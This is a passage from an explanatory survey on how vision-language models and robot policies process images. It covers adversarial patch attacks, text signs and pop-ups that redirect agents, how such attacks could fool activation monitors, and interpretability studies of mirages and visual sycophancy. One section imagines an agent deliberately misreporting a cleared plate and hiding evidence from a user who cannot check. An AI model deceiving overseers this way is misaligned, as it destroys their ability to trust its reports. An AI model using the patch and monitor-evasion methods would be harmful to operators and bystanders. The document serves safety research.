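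*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tries to find the responsible heads more precisely. It argues that the search in *Dyslexify*, which relies on attention weights, becomes noisier in deeper models. Its own method breaks each head's output into sparse features and tests their causal effect, without labelled examples. Even a perfect method would leave developers with a tradeoff, because a kitchen robot that ignores all writing can't be fooled by a label on an apple but also can't use labels to tell vinegar from cleaning fluid.

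### Patches against robot policies

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the damage that patches do to VLAs, mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

Patch attacks on robot policies differ in how much the attacker knows. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, built patches using OpenVLA's internal attention. The attacker in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses some internal information, but sees only the first frames of a run and then must leave one fixed patch in place. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, gave the attacker access only to a related policy, not to the target. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests a patch made for one policy on four others, some with very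 different designs.

| Policy under attack | Patch made using | Success without patch | With random patch | With optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated (Zhang and colleagues) | The same policy | 76.8% | 50.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated (Lu and colleagues) | A related policy | 98.3% | not reported | 5.8% |
| $\pi_0$, simulated (Liu and colleagues) | A different policy | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |
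| OpenVLA, real arm, two tasks (Wang and colleagues) | The same policy | 72% and 58% | not reported | 12% and 8% |
| OpenVLA, real arm, three tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | The same policy | 72% | not reported | 23% |

The column for random patches matters because any unfamiliar coloured square can disturb a policy. For OpenVLA, a random pattern accounted for about a third of the drop in success rate. Without that comparison, a study can't show how much of the damage comes from the patch's design. Some published attack rates also include failures that would have happened anyway. Wang and colleagues report that 81% of simulated runs failed after an attacker had seen 30 frames, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 23% of LIBERO runs without any patch.

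Still, the attacks have large effects on real robot arms, and keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. Lu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between policies because the policies' visual features are related. A single linear map from one policy's features predicted about 65% of the variance in the other's, so a patch that shifts one set of features tends to shift the other. This fits the view that strong attacks exploit patterns many networks share.

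Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can choose which part of a task fails. In tasks with two objects to move, they put the patch under the second. Only 17 of 600 runs with their two patches succeeded, but in about 89% of the failed runs the robot handled the first object correctly, so an operator who watched only the first half of those runs would have seen nothing wrong. Placement mattered a great deal, as $\pi_0$ still succeeded in 50% to 77% of runs when one of the patches was elsewhere on the table.

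### Repairing the policy's attention

Simple image processing hardly helps. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred every frame before it reached the policy, the failure rate fell from 81% to about 80%.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a repair based on what the patch does inside OpenVLA. In their attention maps, the positions that compute the movement attend to the patch instead of the bowl or the gripper. Attention maps alone are weak evidence about causes, so the repair is also a useful test. The researchers gave clean images to a frozen copy of the policy, which served as the teacher, and altered images to a second copy. They then trained only the second copy's vision encoder, so that the copy's visual features and attention from the action positions matched the teacher's.

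In simulation, the repaired policy failed 28.6% of the time under attack, down from 100% before the repair, and its performance on clean scenes hardly changed. The result is much more convincing because the attacker had remade the patch for the repaired policy. On one group of tasks, leaving out the attention part of the training raised failures under attack from 17.0% to 87.5%, which supports the claim that diverted attention causes much of the damage.

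On the real arm, success under attack rose from 23% to 65%, close to the 72% without a patch. But this test used the original printed patch, not one remade to defeat the repair. The attacker in simulation also kept using the same method, and a different method might expose another weakness.

### Signs and screens that give orders

Most of these patches make a robot fail at its task, but readable text can also redirect an agent to a different one. Because a VLM processes images and words together, an instruction written on a sign can reach the same layers as the user's instruction. Developers can train the model to treat the two differently, but the basic architecture does not separate them.

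In 2024, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang added pop-ups to the screens of two test environments for computer-using agents. The agents clicked the pop-ups in 86% of cases on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups did not solve the problem. In 2025, Luis Burbano and colleagues put misleading signs in front of agents that landed drones, drove and tracked objects, and also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle. The models behind these agents are now a year or more old, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

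The defences built for CLIP are hard to apply to agents. An agent that books a train has to read the screen, so suppressing its text features would stop it from working. The overseer would have to find out whether the agent treats a piece of text as information or as an instruction, and the vision encoder's features can't show this because the encoder doesn't receive the user's request.

### What a monitor would see

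Suppose an overseer adds a linear probe that detects "bowl on the plate" from the backbone's activations and stops the arm before it puts something on top of the bowl. If an adversarial patch changes the encoder's output so that the bowl no longer registers, the policy and the probe work from the same wrong vectors, and the probe doesn't stop the arm. Asking the agent wouldn't help either. If it writes "the plate is empty", the statement agrees with its activations, so a check for misreports would pass it.

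If a patch only diverts attention in the later layers, the encoder's features may still represent the bowl, and a probe on them could reveal a mismatch with the movement. A second vision model is safer than a probe on the first, but the transfer results suggest that one patch can work against both. I would put more trust in a check that does not depend on the camera, such as a force sensor in the gripper.

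An attack might also be detectable from the number of features it activates, which should be unusually high if it works through interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted active SAE features in the last stage of ResNet18, an image classifier. The average was 126 for clean images and 351 under a strong attack that refines the image in many steps. The reported standard errors imply spreads of about 22 and 36 features, so an alarm set at 200 active features would probably separate the two groups well. But it would miss a simpler, one-step attack, which raised the average only to 128.

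Gorton and Lewis did not test a detector, and an attacker who knew about one could try to keep the count low. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarial images, some of which used hidden layers, by designing attacks specifically to evade them.

There seems to be no comparable test for VLAs. The four patch studies measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether a monitor could have detected the attack from its activations. A convincing test would let the attacker redesign the patch to defeat both the policy and the monitor. It would also count false alarms in scenes with harmless posters and stickers, because operators would soon switch off a monitor that stops the robot for every unfamiliar pattern.

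## How image content reaches a multimodal model's words

Suppose someone asks a VLM what is on the plate, and it answers "a bowl". The language model produces that word at its last layer, dozens of layers after it receives the image vectors. The bowl in the picture may have caused the answer, or the language model may have produced it because bowls often go with plates in the training text. Features in the vision encoder can't show which happened, because the encoder finishes before the language model starts.

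### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model applies attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at each position.

MLPs make features hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so circuits quickly become too large to read. They replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network with few active features that learns to imitate it. Whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

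$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines what switches it on, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's running vector when active. The transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, so researchers also record the error, $e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$.

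### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out the rest of the method for a language model that reads only text. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and run the resulting replacement model on one prompt. They then freeze the remaining non-linearities at their values on that prompt: how much each position attended to the others, how strongly each layer rescaled its input, and which ReLUs were on. Every other operation is addition or multiplication by a constant, so the input to any feature is a sum of separate contributions.

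These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output words and the errors $e(x)$. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight. The virtual weight measures how well the source's decoder vector matches the target's encoder vector, after the matrix $J$ has carried it through the frozen attention and rescaling. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, notes that the weight between two features is the same for every input if the path runs only through MLPs. If the path passes through attention, the weight is valid for one prompt only.

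For example, a VLM might be shown a bowl on a plate and have to complete "On the plate is a". The graph has three main nodes: a "curved rim" feature at one image patch, a "bowl" feature at the last word of the prompt, and the score for the output word "bowl". The rim feature has activation 4 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Attention passes on half of what is at the patch, so $J$ halves this vector to (0.3, 0.4). The "bowl" feature's encoder vector is (1, 0), so the virtual weight is 0.3 and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. An error node adds 0.3, which brings the "bowl" feature's activation to 1.5.

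| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rim → "bowl" feature | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Error → "bowl" feature | – | – | 0.3 |
| "Bowl" feature → word "bowl" | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Rim → word "bowl" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Silencing the rim feature should cut the word's score from 3.4 to 0.6, because only the error node's 0.3 would still reach the "bowl" feature. This prediction assumes that attention doesn't change. In the real model, attention might shift to another patch that shows the bowl, and the score might hardly fall. The graph also leaves a fifth of the "bowl" feature's input unexplained, as the error node shows. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening on the model.

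### Tracing answers in Gemma

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4B, a small open VLM from Google. The model's SigLIP encoder turns an image into 4,096 patch vectors and pools them into 256, which enter a 34-layer language model. The team trained one transcoder per layer on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers.

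To label a feature, the researchers looked at the inputs that activated it most. This is harder for image positions than for words, because the encoder's own attention has already mixed information from across the picture. They mapped that attention, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced causes in VLMs and similarly found that the image positions with a strong effect on the answer often lay outside the relevant object. An overseer who checks only the patches that show the object could therefore miss others that strongly affect the answer.

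Features that respond to both an object's appearance and its name appeared only from about layer 20. In earlier layers, most features responded to either images or text, although some features for numerals may combine the two sooner. For a picture of Mars, general "planet" features fed more specific ones, which fed a joint feature for the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". The picture also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though it showed neither. An overseer who saw an active "space shuttle" feature could wrongly conclude that the model had detected a shuttle in the picture.

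The team also traced why the model answered 5 when given an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". In the graph, a visual feature for hands was connected to the number five, which led straight to the output. The graph had no feature for six, and the score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits. The model can represent some counts, since it has features for groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues suspect that the encoder did not pass on a strong enough representation of the sixth finger, but they acknowledge that the language model may have ignored it. The graph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a feature missing from it may still exist in the model and be missing only from the transcoder's dictionary.

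To test their circuits, the researchers changed features while the model ran. In one case they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on features they had found in a graph for Earth. Later features and the final output changed to Earth. This is better evidence than the graph alone, but the researchers judged the results by inspection, without a success rate. They also ran all the interventions on the replacement model, so an edit that works there might fail in Gemma itself wherever the transcoders approximate it poorly.

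The method also takes a lot of work. Human experts grouped the features and drew the final circuits, and computing the activations needed to label about 1,000 features took 20 hours on a high-end GPU. It suits a developer investigating one failure after the fact. Yang and colleagues studied only this one model, so their work doesn't show whether the layer-20 boundary holds in larger VLMs.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They scored each image patch by its features' estimated effect on a word in a caption, then deleted the ten highest-scoring patches. Deleting the patches selected using the transcoder lowered the word's probability more than deleting those selected using the SAE, though the evidence is example pictures, not an average over many.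 As a control, the team paired photographs with unrelated questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", and deleting the top patches changed almost nothing, as it should.

They also tried to detect hallucinations, meaning answers the image does not support, from the shape of the graph. GPT-5 labeled the test answers, 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A classifier using five measurements, such as how far apart in the sequence the connected tokens were, reached an AUROC of 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random correct answer, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.60, the same as a monitor that catches 60% of hallucinations but also flags 40% of correct answers. That is too weak for practical use, and in such a small sample even the random baseline scored 0.55.

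### Editing what the encoder passes on

Stevens and colleagues changed the output of small networks by editing SAE features in a vision encoder. A full language model is a harder test, because the edit could lose its effect over the model's many layers. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, ran this test on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that uses CLIP as its encoder. They trained an SAE on CLIP's patch vectors, then clamped one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ at every patch.

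The SAE's decoder turned the edited code back into patch vectors, which were passed to an unchanged language model. When the model was given a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem, raising a "pencil" feature made the poem drift towards pencils until it was about nothing else. Negative feature values removed objects from the model's descriptions. For a photograph of strawberries and knives on a cutting board, the model first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

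In a larger test, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 100 and asked for a one-word description. They used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the pictures that most activate the edited feature. CLIP similarity averages 0.283 between a picture and its correct category name, compared with 0.185 for a random pairing.

| Input | Similarity without edit | Similarity with edit |
|---|---|---|
| White picture, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
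| 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The edit moves the score about two-thirds of the way from its unedited value to that of a correct name. This shows that the features affect the model's words, mostly with the meaning that their pictures suggest. The result would be more convincing if the scores didn't come from CLIP, which is also the network the researchers edited.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how cleanly this kind of editing works. They tried to remove or replace one object in each of 100 photographs, and a language model judged the new descriptions. Their own method uses features from an SAE for text to edit the image vectors inside the multimodal model's language model. To make this possible, they trained a new projector whose output that SAE can reconstruct.

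| Method and task | Worked cleanly | Worked, but with invented details | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features at all patches, removal | 11 | 84 | 5 |
| CLIP features at the object's patches, removal | 24 | 23 | 53 |
| Text features with a DINOv2 encoder, removal | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| CLIP features at all patches, replacement | 8 | 49 | 43 |
| Text features with a DINOv2 encoder, replacement | 59 | 28 | 13 |

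Removing an object by editing CLIP features at all patches failed in only 5 of 100 cases, but it usually made the model describe things that were not in the photograph. Editing only the object's patches caused fewer invented details but failed more than half the time. The text features with DINOv2 did better, but still caused invented details in about half of the removals. When the researchers edited out a cat on a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. An overseer who suppresses a feature to see whether an agent depends on it may therefore be testing the agent on a scene with an imaginary object added.

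The encoder matters as much as the editing method. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, the text features failed to remove the object in 78 of 100 cases. Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the image position where an object's feature was most active fell on that object. With DINOv2 and their smallest language model, it did 93% of the time, compared with 20% for CLIP. Developers who want to edit or monitor single objects have a reason to choose an encoder like DINOv2, although its features are harder for people to label than those of most other encoders.

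### Lost on the way, or present and unused

Editing a feature shows that the feature can change the model's words. But in normal use, the information may be lost before it affects them, and the language model can often produce a plausible answer without an image.

Some image content is lost before it reaches the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared the original SigLIP with a version trained further as part of a VLM, whose output was measured after the projector. Probes did better on the original in all six tasks. The language model then refined the visual information in its first layers and lost some of it in later ones. On three tasks, all of which involved outlining objects, probe performance in the language model stayed below that of the original SigLIP.

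In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the projector and found that 40% to 60% of them had changed. That alone doesn't prove that information was lost, since stretching a space changes distances without destroying anything. They found stronger evidence when they tried to reconstruct each patch's original vector from its projected version. Poorly reconstructed patches predicted which questions the model would struggle with.

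In other cases the information survives and the answer is still wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with a third added. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited pictures. In 131 of the 138 pairs whose original it counted correctly, it gave the same number for the edited picture.

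The researchers trained a probe at every layer to read the count from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar number, a reliable probe in some middle layer put the probability of the true count above one half. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter version was 62.5%. For the remaining failures, the encoder may have lost the extra leg, or the count may have stayed at the image positions, which the probes did not cover.

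Zhou and colleagues tested whether the readable count affected the model's answer. During the run on the normal picture, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time, and measured how much the score of the true count rose relative to the familiar one. The rise was 0.067 when they swapped just before layer 27 and 0.223 just after it, and almost all the difference arose in that layer's attention step. The rise reached 0.301 at the output, which multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only 1.35.

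The jump may occur because attention in layer 27 fetches the count again from the image positions. Those positions still held the normal picture, so an earlier swap would have had little effect. In that case, the count the probe read in the middle layers was mostly a by-product. Researchers could try the same combination of probe and swap on the six-fingered hand, starting with a probe for the number of fingers at the encoder's output.

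### When the image wins

In other tests, images override what VLMs learned in training. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pairs unfinished sentences that have an obvious ending with pictures that contradict it. For "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78% without a picture. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" falls to 17% and "sun" reaches 26%. Across 436 such cases, the usual ending was more probable than the one shown in the picture only 27% of the time.

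To find out which parts of the model caused this, the researchers applied the final output step to intermediate activations and checked which word each part favoured. Attention tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while MLPs tended to favour the usual ending. A few attention heads in the late layers favoured one word or the other especially strongly. The 20 heads that most favoured the word matching the picture gave about 60% of their attention to image positions, compared with 22% for the average head.

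At the last token, the team then multiplied the picture heads' attention to the image by $1-\lambda$, and multiplied attention to text by $1+\lambda$ in the 20 heads that most favoured the usual ending. With a positive $\lambda$, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the usual ending up to 74% of the time, and the larger Gemma3-12B up to 83%. A negative $\lambda$ lowered this to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

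Turning down the picture heads did not reduce accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, so these heads seem to matter mainly when a picture conflicts with the model's knowledge. Their attention also indicates where the conflict is. In 20 pictures, Gemma3-12B's picture heads typically gave the odd object about four times as much attention as the background. An overseer could monitor these heads for signs of a conflict, though Ortu and colleagues did not test that use.

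The wolf and ostrich results may differ because the model has to extract different kinds of information from the pictures. The sun is a large object with its own name, while a third leg changes only a count. The wolf experiment also doesn't show how often images override a model's expectations in general, because it compares one pair of words per picture and the researchers dropped cases in which the model already preferred the odd ending without the picture.

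### The worker and the excavator

Such a conflict can make a safety monitor on a building site raise false alarms. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Xiaoshan Zhou (2026) asked two VLMs whether an excavator might strike the worker in a picture, allowing only HAZARD or SAFE as an answer. The pictures came in 355 pairs, with the same cut-out worker pasted near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 74% of the distant workers, and InternVL3.5-8B did so for all of them.

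A model that wrongly answers HAZARD might not register the worker or the machine, might not encode the distance between them, or might encode the distance and still give the wrong answer. Linear probes detected both objects almost perfectly in Qwen. Probes for near versus far reached an AUROC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL, while the models' own hazard scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have missed the distance information in Qwen, where the best single feature for it scored 0.55, close to guessing.

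Distance did affect the answers. The near picture got the higher hazard score in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. To see what outweighed distance, Zhou also tested each scene without a worker. The table gives the average HAZARD score minus the SAFE score, so a positive number means the model answers HAZARD.

| Scene | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 8.03 |
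| Worker close | 1.31 | 9.06 |

In Qwen, adding a distant worker raises the score by 1.48, enough to cross zero. Moving the worker into the danger zone adds another 0.62. The presence of both the worker and the excavator therefore affects the score 2.4 times as much as the distance between them. In InternVL the ratio is 3.2, and the excavator and the question are enough to produce HAZARD without a worker. The distance probe also works better on InternVL than on Qwen, so encoding a relation well does not guarantee a good answer.

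Zhou then tried to repair the models. Removing eight attention heads linked to distance narrowed Qwen's gap between near and far pictures by about 11% but left the scores of far pictures unchanged. The share of far pictures cleared changed by 0.3 points when Zhou steered against a direction that separated false alarms from correct answers. The best repair lowered the hazard score along another direction, but only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away.

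| Change to Qwen | Far pictures called safe | Near pictures called hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 85.6% |
| Push on every picture | 70.1% | 57.4% |
| Push only if the probe indicates "far" | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Stricter threshold, no push | 35.5% | 77.5% |

Any change that lowers all hazard scores will clear more safe scenes, so the comparison with the stricter threshold matters. At the same detection rate, the push guided by the probe cleared 22 points more of the safe scenes than the threshold did. None of the pushes changed any answers in InternVL, where the starting score was too high. Using the distance probe directly would have worked better. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 in Qwen, compared with 0.68 for the repaired answers, and 0.83 in InternVL.

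These results all come from images with pasted-in workers, however. On 140 unedited photographs that each showed a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe ones, so its false alarms were just as bad as on the edited images. The distance probe, though, fell to an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to chance. The probe may have learned something specific to one upright cut-out figure on flat ground, in which case Qwen still encodes the distance but doesn't use it. Or Qwen may not encode the distance in crowded real scenes. Deciding between these explanations would require training a new probe on real photographs, some with workers at a safe distance from machines and some with workers dangerously close.

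## When a model's report differs from what it saw

The uncertainty about why Qwen called distant workers hazards applies to any false report. Suppose the robot's planning VLM writes "the plate is empty" while a bowl is on it. The model may not have perceived the bowl. It may have guessed, because a request to put a bowl on a plate usually implies that the plate is empty. It may have registered the bowl but given the answer that the wording of the question seemed to suggest. Or it may have registered the bowl and written the opposite to mislead the user, perhaps to hide that it had failed to clear the plate earlier. The report is the same in every case, but each case needs a different fix, and the last would be a reason to distrust everything else the agent writes.

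### Evidence that separates the four cases

An overseer can probe the activations for a representation of the bowl, replace the picture with a blank one, and remove whatever encouraged the model to answer "empty."

| What happened | Is the bowl decodable? | Picture replaced with a blank one | Reason to say "empty" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | No | Answer may change | Answer stays false |
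| Guessed from the text | Yes or no | Answer stays the same | Answer stays false |
| Said what was expected | Yes | Answer may change | True once the wording no longer suggests "empty" |
| Misled on purpose | Yes | Answer may change | True once a false belief no longer helps the agent |

These predictions are rough. A probe can miss the bowl if the model encodes it at positions the probe doesn't cover. The last two rows are also hard to tell apart, because training can produce a fixed habit of denying mistakes. It would be better evidence of intent if the agent's denials depended on what the user could check. If an agent admits its mistake with the bowl when the user has a second camera, denies it when the user doesn't, and turns the plate out of view, it is probably using a representation of what the user can find out, since a fixed habit wouldn't produce that pattern.

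If a probe finds the bowl, that counts against the first case but does little to decide among the others. Information about the bowl may be decodable but unused, as the leg count may have been in the ostrich pictures. It may also be in a different network. If the arm's VLA encodes the bowl but the VLM that writes the report does not, the report is false but not a lie. To call a false report deceptive, an overseer needs evidence that the model chose the words because of the belief they would cause. A probe for the bowl does not provide that evidence because it does not measure how the model selects its answer.

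### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Guessing is easiest to study when the model is given no image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without the images. They call it a mirage when a model describes visual details anyway and shows no sign of doubt, and they distinguish this from a hallucination, which adds a false detail to a real input. The leading 2025 models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to such questions, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

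A model can invent alarming diagnoses for images it never received. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. Its answers named an illness more often than a normal finding, and the illnesses included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

Mirages also inflate test results. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the pictures and calculated

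$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}}$$

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the pictures. Some of that is luck, since the mirage score isn't corrected for chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with pictures would score about 50% without them by guessing at random, which gives a mirage score of 0.67.

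They also took a small language model that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the questions must contain cues to the answers, much as the photographer's tag was a cue that an image contained a horse. The small model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a plausible account of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used the X-ray.

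When the researchers told a model that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it did much worse than when they didn't mention that the picture was missing. They think this hints that mirages involve a different mechanism from ordinary guessing. But the instruction to guess also changes the prompt and may just make the model more cautious. The answers also don't show whether a model that describes a missing picture has detected its absence.

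### Searching for mirages when there is a picture

A model might ignore a picture it was given, and we couldn't tell this from the answer alone. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations. To label data for their probes, they had each model answer every question twice, once with the picture and once without. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical word counts), they labelled the answer given with the picture as mirage-like. If the model replied that it could not tell when run without the picture, they labelled the answer given with the picture as not mirage-like. They left out all other cases.

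This label can be wrong about individual answers. Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows evidence of pneumonia, and it does. The model may examine the X-ray carefully and answer yes, but also guess yes when the X-ray is missing. The label would then count its careful answer as a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is a heuristic and may be noisy.

To control more carefully for wording, the researchers had a language model rephrase each question four times and kept the questions for which some versions led to a mirage label and others did not. Each pair shared a picture and had nearly the same text. The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from two open VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. As a baseline, they used a simple classifier to predict the label from the words of the answer. Guessing would score about 50%.

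| Questions | Ovis: probe | Ovis: words only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

On the radiology questions, the activations clearly contain information that the model's words don't. Elsewhere the evidence is weak, since Qwen's probe was only seven or eight points better than guessing.

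Another kind of probe reached 97.4% accuracy on the radiology questions. Its input is the activation with the picture minus the activation without it. Its accuracy is less impressive because the label also comes from comparing the runs with and without the picture. The researchers mostly averaged activations over the words of the answer, so if the two answers are nearly identical, the difference between their activations should be small. The probe could then recover the label without detecting how the model used the picture. The researchers also found no signal in the vision encoder or the projector, but this was inevitable for their paired questions, because both questions in a pair share one picture and these components process it before the question has any influence.

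Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that their label combines two behaviours. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms activations like those a real picture would cause, and answers from this "spurious image". Their evidence is how much the text of a question $Q$ raises the probability of the correct answer $a^*$, compared with a bare prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

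$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text lowered the probability by about a third. Mirage-like answers were still common on VQA-RAD, and the researchers infer that many of them came from imagined visual content. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by changing activations.

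If spurious images exist, a check for misreports would miss them. The activations would encode pneumonia and the model would report it, so the overseer would find no contradiction. Blanking the picture would be a better test, because the model would still encode and report pneumonia.

### Three measurements with a black picture

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used that test to sort answers into types. They asked nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each, once with the real picture and once with a black one, and took three measurements per question.

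The first is whether the model registers that the picture is blank. They measured how much more probable the model finds statements such as "The image is completely black" when the picture really is black:

$$\mathrm{LAD} = \max_{a}\,\big[S(a \mid \text{black}) - S(a \mid \text{real})\big]$$

where $S(a)$ is the average log-probability per token of statement $a$. If the average is −5 with the real picture and −2 with the black one, LAD is 3. A value above 1.5 counts as registering the blank.

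They then measured how much the answer depends on the picture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's word probabilities in the two runs:

$$\mathrm{VNS} = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{real})\,\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{real})}{P(w \mid \text{black})}$$

For answers of several words, they averaged this over the 30% of positions where it was largest. A value above 1 means the picture matters. Suppose the question is "What is on the plate?" and, with the real picture, the model gives "bowl" a probability of 0.9 and "food" 0.1. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4 with the black picture, VNS is 0.23, and the model is mostly answering from the text. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.8 instead, VNS is 1.15, so the picture matters.

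Finally, a language model classified the answer to the black picture as a refusal or invented content. In the second example, a model that answers "food" has changed its probabilities in response to the black picture, yet it still names something the picture doesn't show. Hong and Quan call this visual sycophancy. They use "sycophancy" narrowly, since no user was pressuring the models.

| Type | Registers the blank | Picture matters | Response to black picture | Share of 9,000 cases |
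|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses or reports the blank | 47.8% |

Models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy in 71.8% of cases and LLaVA-NeXT-7B in 4.3%. Larger size did not eliminate it within a model family, but a newer generation of Qwen hardly showed it.

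| Model | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 34.7% | 48.0% | 16.9% |

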